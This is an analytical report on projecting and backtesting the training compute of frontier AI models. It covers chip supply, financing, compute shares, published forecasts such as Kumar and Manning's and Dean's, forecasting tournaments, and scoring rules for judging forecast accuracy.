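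An 8-bit number format could double both totals, and linking several sites could raise them further. Using only half the site would halve them. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each opened six months late, the largest site in January 2028 would have 2.0 million H100e, and the range would fall to between 8e27 and 1.8e28 FLOP.

Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would instead give about 6e28 FLOP in mid-2028. On the same assumptions, a training run of that size would require 7 million H100e running for 8.6 months. OpenAI's chips needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025. At that rate, the run would need nearly 8 gigawatts, although newer chips should need less power per H100e.

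*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past trends continued, the leading system would reach about that size only in 2030. It would then have two million chips, cost 200 billion dollars in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about 35 billion dollars, according to Epoch AI. A developer could assemble 8 gigawatts from several sites, but that would be a large part of its total capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts its total capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

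### Growth in chip supply

Since 2024, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia was increasing production of the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are still growing fast. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (Epoch AI).

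Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. That is growth in the stock of chips, while the 2.5x is growth in new sales. After a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added two units of capacity for every unit that existed at the start of the year. If sales then grow 2.5x a year, buyers add 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The stock grows from 3 units to 8 and then to 20.5, an increase of 2.7x and then 2.6x. Epoch AI's latest figure for annual capacity growth, from November 2026, is also 2.6x.

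Factories may not be able to raise output even if customers will pay more. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit (Epoch AI). Production of the processors themselves was not the limit. A forecaster who tracks only processor factories could therefore miss these bottlenecks.

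### How long a rising share can cover the gap

If the largest run grows 5x a year and supply grows 2.5x, the run's share of the world's computing doubles every year. The share can't pass 100 per cent, so the two growth rates can't both continue indefinitely. The time until the share reaches a ceiling is

$$T = \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/s_0)}{\ln(g_{\text{run}}/g_{\text{supply}})}$$

where s₀ is the starting share, s_max is the ceiling and each g is a yearly growth factor.

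Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. By the end of 2025, customers had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier. If chips take three months to install, the world had roughly 9 million H100 equivalents in operation in mid-2025, enough to supply 79 billion H100-hours a year. Grok 4 therefore used about 0.3 per cent of the world's capacity for a year.

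The ceiling depends on how much of the world's capacity one developer controls and how much of that it will commit to a single run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operational capacity at the end of 2025. The table uses an assumed run length of 8.6 months.

| Developer's share of world capacity | Part of it used for the run | Share of a year's computing | Years from mid-2025 |
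|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| 15% | 50% | 5.4% | 4.1 |
| 40% | 50% | 14% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 72% | 7.9 |

A developer of OpenAI's present relative size could stay on a 5x trend until 2028 or 2029. After that, it would have to take capacity from the rest of the industry. A twofold error in the starting point, Grok 4's share, would move each date by only one year.

The arithmetic gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but growth can slow much earlier. Press reports about GPT-6 Astra's chips and training time imply that it took 540 to 720 million H100e-hours. The world had roughly 25 million H100e in operation by mid-2026, so Astra also used about 0.3 per cent of the computing those chips could do in a year. Fourteen months of doubling would have raised the share to 0.7 per cent.

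Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to whole companies. If two leading developers have 20 per cent of world capacity and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total.

### Spending and financing

Supply could grow faster if buyers spent more. Since 2023, the computing a dollar buys has risen 1.49x a year, so for chip sales to grow 2.5x a year, spending must grow about 1.7x a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown at about that rate.

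Raising supply growth to 5x a year would require spending to grow 3.4x a year. Epoch AI suggests that spending could start at perhaps 1 trillion dollars in 2027, a little under 1 per cent of world output. Two years of 3.4x growth would raise that to 11 trillion dollars, about a tenth of world output. Epoch AI argues that even 4x growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

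The cost of a single run is a much weaker constraint. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the training cost of 45 models, counting energy and the hardware's loss of value during the run. This cost grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than 1 billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives growth of 3.5x a year.

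Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost 40 million dollars to train and that its hardware cost 800 million to buy. Before a company can start training, it needs enough money to buy the hardware or a supplier willing to rent it to them.

So far, lenders have provided such sums. Epoch AI describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs in which investors committed 34.5 billion dollars to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale, promised to cover most of the losses on 30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 per cent interest, and the 4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 per cent. The firms behind the deal plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028.

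Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case is good evidence that a young company can borrow on this scale, but most of the money depended on a guarantee from Broadcom, a supplier. Broadcom's own income would fall if demand for AI chips fell, so its guarantee would be weakest when lenders were most likely to need it. The cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they must borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding.

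### Dividing a total among models

Most projections from inputs concern the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead use a four-step model to forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds, such as the 1e25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act.

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI. In their data on notable models, total training compute grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* has all AI compute growing 3.4x a year, the product of 2.25x growth in usable capacity and 1.5x growth in the share that AI developers use. Kumar and Manning average the two rates, giving Dean's three times the weight, to get 4.1x a year, and then add random variation.

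They then assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work.

The third step sets the size of the largest run as a share of that year's training compute. In past data, excluding 2018 as an outlier, the share ranged from about 10 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2020. Kumar and Manning draw the share from a range of 5 to 50 per cent, with a median of about 16 per cent.

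Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. If m is a model's size relative to the largest, the fraction of compute that goes to models of that size or smaller is

$$A(m) = m^k$$

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90 per cent of the compute, and models between ten and a hundred times smaller receive 9 per cent. The program draws models at random within each size range until they use up its compute, and repeats the whole simulation 1,000 times.

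The median forecast is 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 1e26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. Kumar and Manning also published results under other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Above 1e25 FLOP by end of 2028 | Above 1e27 FLOP by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 (103 to 306) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Historical growth gets 10% of the weight | 150 (88 to 268) | 15 (2 to 37) |
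| Historical growth gets 50% of the weight | 195 (115 to 363) | 41 (21 to 77) |
| Training gets 90% of compute, then 70% from 2026 | 221 (132 to 380) | 40 (20 to 77) |
| Largest run's share is equally likely anywhere from 5% to 50% | 137 (88 to 287) | 26 (12 to 51) |

The counts near the frontier are the most sensitive. Raising the weight on historical growth from 10 to 50 per cent increases the median count above 1e25 FLOP by 30 per cent but nearly triples the count above 1e27.

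The same inputs give an estimate of the largest training run in 2028. Kumar and Manning take GPT-4o, at 3.8e25 FLOP, to be the largest model of 2024 and to have used a tenth of that year's training compute. With four years of 4.1x annual growth and a smaller share of compute going to training, total training compute reaches about 8e28 FLOP in 2028. The largest run would then use 1.3e28 FLOP at the median share of that total, 4e27 at 5 per cent and 4e28 at 50 per cent. Uncertainty about this share alone therefore spans a factor of ten.

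Kumar and Manning checked the model by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the actual counts. For 2023, the forecast was 54 models above 1e23 FLOP, with an interval of 36 to 128, and the actual count was also 54. All the actual counts fell within the 90 per cent intervals, which were wide. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for their forecasts, but they had set the model's parameters from data for 2017 to 2023, so the check shows only that the model can reproduce data it was fitted to.

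The count for 2024 is a better test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fit. Their model predicted 23 AI models above 1e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had recorded 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the largest model of 2024 to its recorded size, which a forecaster at the end of 2023 would not have known. This removed one of the main sources of error.

### A slowdown taken from a company's plans

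Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study how slower growth in compute would affect the length of task that AI systems can complete. For this they need a projection of OpenAI's compute, which they start from the company's spending plans.

They estimate OpenAI's past spending on R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and convert dollars into FLOP using assumptions about chips, prices and utilisation. For compute spending up to 2030, they use OpenAI's forecast, which the news outlet The Information reported in September 2025. They assume FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. After 2030, they hold growth at its 2029 to 2030 rate.

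In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so the slowdown delays progress. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on its old trend. They assume that better software can't speed up AI research without more compute, and they call the scenario primarily illustrative.

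No line fitted to past compute could produce the slowdown in this path. But the source is a single internal forecast from 2025, and a company may revise its plans many times before 2030. The price assumption is also uncertain. If the 2026 rise in chip rental prices lasts, the same budget will buy less compute.

The path covers all of OpenAI's R&D compute, including experiments, so it is not a forecast of the largest run. In one appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume training takes a tenth of the total. If that share stays constant, growth in the largest run's compute should slow when growth in the total does. If OpenAI shifts computing from experiments to training, the largest run's compute could keep growing for several more years.

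### Uncertain shares

The main weakness of projecting from inputs is uncertainty about how much compute goes to final training runs. The evidence is thin, and estimates have changed greatly. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which puts the final run at 25 to 83 per cent of the total. Denain and Wu's estimates are lower, at 10 to 23 per cent, partly because their totals include research unrelated to any released model.

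If errors in the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose a forecaster can predict a developer's total capacity two or three years ahead to within a factor of 1.5, the length of the run to within 1.5, utilisation to within 1.3 and the share of chips used for the run to within 3. The combined error is a factor of about 3.6, and the share accounts for three quarters of the variance. Knowing the developer's total capacity exactly would reduce the combined error only to a factor of about 3.3.

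That is slightly worse than the factor of 2.9 from the fixed-line projection for Grok 4's successors, and much better than the factor of 10 from the random walk. Unlike those two methods, a projection from inputs can include the date when training time stops growing, or a specific year in which no larger site opens.

The dates are uncertain because announced capacity is only planned. Hyperion's schedule, for example, goes from no computing capacity in December 2026 to 3.7 million H100e thirteen months later. Sites waiting for the same chips or electrical equipment are also likely to be late together, as many reportedly were with Nvidia's GB200 in 2025. A forecaster should therefore simulate a delay shared by all sites as well as a separate one for each.

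## How past forecasts of training compute have fared

Forecasts of training compute made since 2018 range from close to the later estimates to thousands of times too high. The largest miss comes from extending the growth rate that OpenAI published in 2018, about 11.5x a year.

### The 2018 growth rate, extended to GPT-4

AlphaGo Zero, one of the last systems in OpenAI's data, came out in October 2017, 5.4 years before GPT-4. Growth of 11.5x a year over that time would multiply compute by about 540,000. The resulting projection for GPT-4 depends heavily on the starting value for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth since AlexNet implies about 1.4e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, far above Epoch AI's later estimate.

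| AlphaGo Zero's compute, FLOP | Extended trend in March 2023, FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 (2.1e25) | Growth that would have matched GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4e23 (OpenAI, 2018) | 7.6e28 | 3,600 times too high | 2.5x a year |
| 6.5e20 (Epoch AI, later) | 3.5e26 | 17 times too high | 6.8x a year |

A forecaster in 2018 had only the higher starting value, so a factor of 3,600 is the fairer measure of the error. Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute can't explain the error, because the extended trend is more than 100 times the upper end of even the "Speculative" interval for that model. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the error comes from the starting value and one third from the growth rate.

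The forecast would have missed even with a wide interval for the growth rate. At 4x a year, the low end of Sevilla and colleagues' interval for OpenAI's period, compute would still have grown from 1.4e23 FLOP to about ten times GPT-4's.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

In 2024, Epoch AI checked its recommended growth rate of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) to the training compute of two models that already existed. The table gives Epoch AI's results for 4x and 5x and the same calculation for three other rates.

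| Growth per year from GPT-3 | March 2023, FLOP | December 2023, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8e24 | 2e25 |
| 4x | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| 5x | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| 6.9x | 7e25 | 3e26 |
| 11.5x | 3e26 | 2e27 |
| Estimated compute | 2e25 (GPT-4) | 5e25 (Gemini Ultra) |

Both models fall between the 4x and 5x values, so the rate describes the period well. This isn't a true backtest, though, because Epoch AI fitted the rate to data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

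Epoch AI also made projections using only data from before GPT-3. For notable models released between 2010 and June 2020, it estimated that training compute grew 3.2x a year (90 per cent interval 2.7x to 3.8x). For frontier models, the estimate was 6.9x a year (5.9x to 8.0x). Epoch AI called the projections reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but neither interval contains the 4.5x a year at which compute grew from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A forecaster interested in the largest runs would probably have chosen the frontier rate, and so would have projected more than three times GPT-4's compute and about five times Gemini Ultra's.

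Even this version benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI tripled its collection of compute estimates between its 2022 and 2024 analyses, so much of its "data before GPT-3" was not available in 2020. The best-known published growth rate at the time was OpenAI's 11.5x a year, and extrapolating from it overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 14.

The recommendation of 4x to 5x has since had one real test. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at that rate gives 4.5e26 to 6.5e26 FLOP for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP, which is within that range. The agreement is encouraging, although Epoch's estimate is itself partly an extrapolation.

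By September 2026 the same range rises to 2.2e27 to 4.1e27 FLOP, above the rough estimate of 6e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The recommended rate may now be too high, unless Astra used an 8-bit format or another company has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

### Forecasts due in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The projection combines the size of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and the historical spread of model sizes. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs, and chose scenarios roughly in line with the average answers.

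Epoch AI's conservative scenario gives about 10 models by the start of 2027. It assumes that developers finish the clusters already under construction but then stop increasing investment. The aggressive scenario gives about 80. Epoch AI presented these as plausible extremes but gave no probability for the range between them, so nobody can check whether it was too narrow, as they could with a 90 per cent interval.

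The counting rules also matter. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A model must also be public and notable to be counted.

Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, includes at least three models above 1e26 FLOP: Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Developers have disclosed too little since then for a meaningful count. Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 1e26 FLOP, which suggests that the true number above that level may be well below 30.

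*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, makes more specific predictions. It projects the compute used in a fictional leading company's training runs, counting pre-training and post-training together.

| Fictional model | Training period | Forecast compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4e27 |
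| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2e28 |

Dean multiplied the world's computing capacity by the leading company's share of it, the part of that share used for training, and the length of the run. For Agent-1, the company would have 9 per cent of 18 million H100e and use 40 per cent of that for training, or about 650,000 H100e. These would perform 4e27 FLOP in eight months at 30 per cent utilisation.

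Dean published the forecast for Agent-0 in April 2025, so it was mostly an estimate of training compute at the time. The forecast is twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest on record. The forecast for Agent-1 also looks too high. In September 2026, seven months after Agent-1 was due, OpenAI called Astra its largest run so far. The rough estimate for Astra is at most a third of Agent-1's compute, and doubling it to allow for an 8-bit format would still leave it below 4e27. Agent-2 is not due until March 2027.

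Dean's forecasts of total capacity have done better. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate is about 20 million. Dean also projected that the leading company's capacity would grow 3.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre power grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and its estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity imply growth of about 4x a year.

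The error probably came from the assumed share of compute that goes into one model. Dean assigned 40 per cent of the company's capacity to training and assumed that all of it went to one run at a time. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for less than 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

An incomplete record can show that a forecast was too low, but rarely that it was too high. One disclosed run of 3e28 FLOP would refute a forecast that no developer would exceed 1e28. If no such run appears, a forecaster who predicted one can claim that the developer kept it secret. Costa found no public compute estimate for any closed 2026 release in the audit sample, so this claim is hard to rule out. Kumar and Manning will face the same difficulty when their forecast falls due at the end of 2028.

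### Forecasts from judgement

Some forecasters weigh the evidence without committing to a formula. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction). One question was how much a developer would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

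Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports forecasts of spending on the largest training run, which participants submitted by 31 October 2022. The median forecast for 2024 was 35 million dollars among superforecasters and 60 million among experts. Superforecasters' answers for 2024 to 2050 implied that spending would grow only 6 to 11 per cent a year, and experts' answers implied 6 to 20 per cent. Cottier and colleagues later found that the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4x a year since 2016.

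The medians for 2024 were also too low. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* had a result of $178 million for one of its target years by October 2024. This was about five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. The XPT and Metaculus questions may count costs differently, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Metaculus users' median for that year was $128 million, with a 50% chance that the cost would be between $60 million and $214 million. They could keep updating after the XPT closed, so the comparison doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

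The participants' reasons help explain the low forecasts. One XPT team wrote that training costs had been stuck at about 10 million dollars, with AlphaZero and PaLM "on the same ballpark". This comparison made later growth look flat because it treated AlphaZero, which generated its own training games, as an ordinary early model. Another team noticed that spending had fallen far behind an earlier trend, which implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost at least 200 million dollars, whereas GPT-3 had cost 4.6 million. Some forecasters may have overreacted to that trend's failure. Others expected a shortage of data to limit GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that it used about eight times PaLM's compute.

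The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, on subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extrapolates the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but none that it beat trend extrapolation. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

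Metaculus also asked about compute directly in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), which took forecasts from January 2021 to March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64e19 FLOP. For one target date, the Metaculus median was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5e24 FLOP, with half of the probability between 6.7e23 and 3.2e24 FLOP.

A second question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), opened in October 2022. For one target year, users gave a median of 2e25 FLOP, with half the probability between 1.3e25 and 3e25, and an 8.5 per cent chance of a run above 1e26. A bell curve fitted to the middle of their distribution would put that chance below 1 per cent, so they allowed for large surprises that an ordinary trend interval would leave out.

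A good forecasting question can fail because of its resolution rules. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would recognise a model of at least 1e26 FLOP before 2026. Users put the chance at 90 per cent. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold.

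RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has more robust rules. The question opened on 17 September 2025 and closes on 1 June 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities that an American and a non-American organisation will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP. A developer's own statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the organisers will consult experts or other research groups. They will void the question if a model published before the question opened turns out to have reached the threshold.

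The threshold is only twice Grok 4's estimated compute. At 4x growth a year, the largest run would have reached it in January 2026. The rough range for Astra's compute includes 1e27 FLOP, so a modest change in assumed utilisation could determine whether its estimate reaches the threshold. An estimate labelled "Speculative" counts as much as one labelled "Confident". Forecasters therefore have to predict what Epoch AI will publish as well as what developers will train.

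### Designing a backtest

To test a method fairly, an analyst picks a past date, fits the method only to the data available then, and forecasts the largest training run one, two and three years ahead. The analyst then moves the date forward by a year and repeats the process, without changing the method after seeing the errors.

Each forecast should be tested using the database as it stood on the date of the forecast. Later versions contain models that nobody had recorded at the time and estimates that researchers have since revised, in AlphaGo Zero's case by a factor of about 200. Old versions are hard to recover. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) republishes Epoch AI's figures in dated archive copies, but the copies from September 2025 and April 2026 both contain data last updated on 12 March 2025, so they provide only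 one version. Costa recorded releases, revisions and corrections as separate dated events, and similar records would make future backtests easier.

The compute figures used to score forecasts also vary in quality. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. An analyst should score forecasts against each group separately, because a trend forecast could otherwise earn credit for matching an estimate that itself relies on an extrapolation, as the one for Grok 4 does.

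To test a method that pools data from several developers, the analyst should leave out one developer at a time, with all of its models, and fit the shared growth rate to the rest. The analyst should then forecast the missing developer's later models using only that rate and the developer's first few models. Leaving out single models makes the test too easy, because one model's compute can be part of another's. Minerva's total includes PaLM's compute, for example, so a method fitted to PaLM already uses most of Minerva's total.

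Any elaborate method should also beat simple rules. The next table shows how three such rules perform on the six large runs used in the earlier three-year projection. Each forecast starts from the previous run. The "average growth so far" rule uses the average growth from ResNeXt-101 in May 2018 to that previous run.

| Run to forecast | Years since previous run | No change | Average growth so far | 11.5x a year |
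|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.9 | 8.1 times too low | 3.0 times too high | 11 times too high |
| GPT-4 | 0.9 | 8.4 times too low | 2.2 times too low | 1.2 times too high |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0.7 | 2.4 times too low | 1.4 times too high | 2.5 times too high |
| Grok 4 | 1.6 | 10 times too low | 1.2 times too high | 4.9 times too high |
| Typical error (geometric mean) | | factor of 6.3 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 3.6 |

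Even OpenAI's rate does better here than assuming no growth. The average-growth rule does best, and a more complex method could improve on it only slightly. These errors are smaller than a real forecaster's would have been, because the calculation uses current estimates, known release dates and runs chosen with hindsight.

### Scoring the uncertainty

A forecast should include a range as well as a central value. Counting how often outcomes fall inside 90 per cent intervals is a useful check, but a forecaster could pass it by giving absurdly wide intervals nine times in ten and impossible ones the rest of the time. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to play such tricks, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For a 90 per cent interval from l to u, one such rule is

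$$\text{score} = (u-l) + 20\,d$$

where d is how far the outcome falls outside the interval, or 0 if it falls inside. All quantities are in OOM, and a lower score is better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10 per cent chance of a miss.

The projection from Grok 4 at 4.2x a year gave two intervals for mid-2028. The fixed-line interval runs from 1.3e28 to 1.1e29 FLOP, a width of 0.93 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the random-walk interval runs from 3.7e27 to 3.7e29 FLOP, a width of 2.0 OOM. If the outcome falls inside both, the fixed line has the better (lower) score, 0.93 against 2.0. If growth slows and the largest run uses only 7.9e27 FLOP, the outcome falls 0.22 OOM below the fixed-line interval, and the fixed line's score rises to about 5.3 while the random walk's stays at 2.0.

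For a complete probability distribution F and an outcome y, the continuous ranked probability score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

The term in bold is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error, so an analyst can compare point forecasts such as Dean's with full distributions on the same scale.

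When a developer has not disclosed its compute, the analyst can score each method at both ends of a plausible range for that compute. If one method scores better throughout the range, the comparison holds. For example, Astra's rough range is 6e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP, and a forecast of 1e27 scores better than one of 4e27 anywhere in it.

### How few tests there are

The forecast errors in a backtest can be numerous but mostly not independent. Suppose an analyst makes a three-year forecast each summer from 2018 to 2022. Consecutive forecasts share two of their three years, so one unexpectedly large training run affects several of them. If yearly shocks are independent and permanent, the five forecasts contain about as much information as two independent ones.

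Because developers face shared shocks, including more of them adds fewer independent tests than their number suggests. If five developers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, as in the earlier example, then using five instead of one over the same years raises the total from two tests to between three and four.

Four independent outcomes are too few to judge whether a method's 90 per cent intervals have the correct coverage. Intervals that really cover only 70 per cent of outcomes will contain all four about 24 per cent of the time, while intervals with the correct coverage will do so only 66 per cent of the time. An analyst needs about 25 independent outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5 per cent significance level. Non-overlapping one-year forecasts of the largest training run, starting in 2018, would not supply that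 many until 2043, even if developers had continued to disclose enough to score them.
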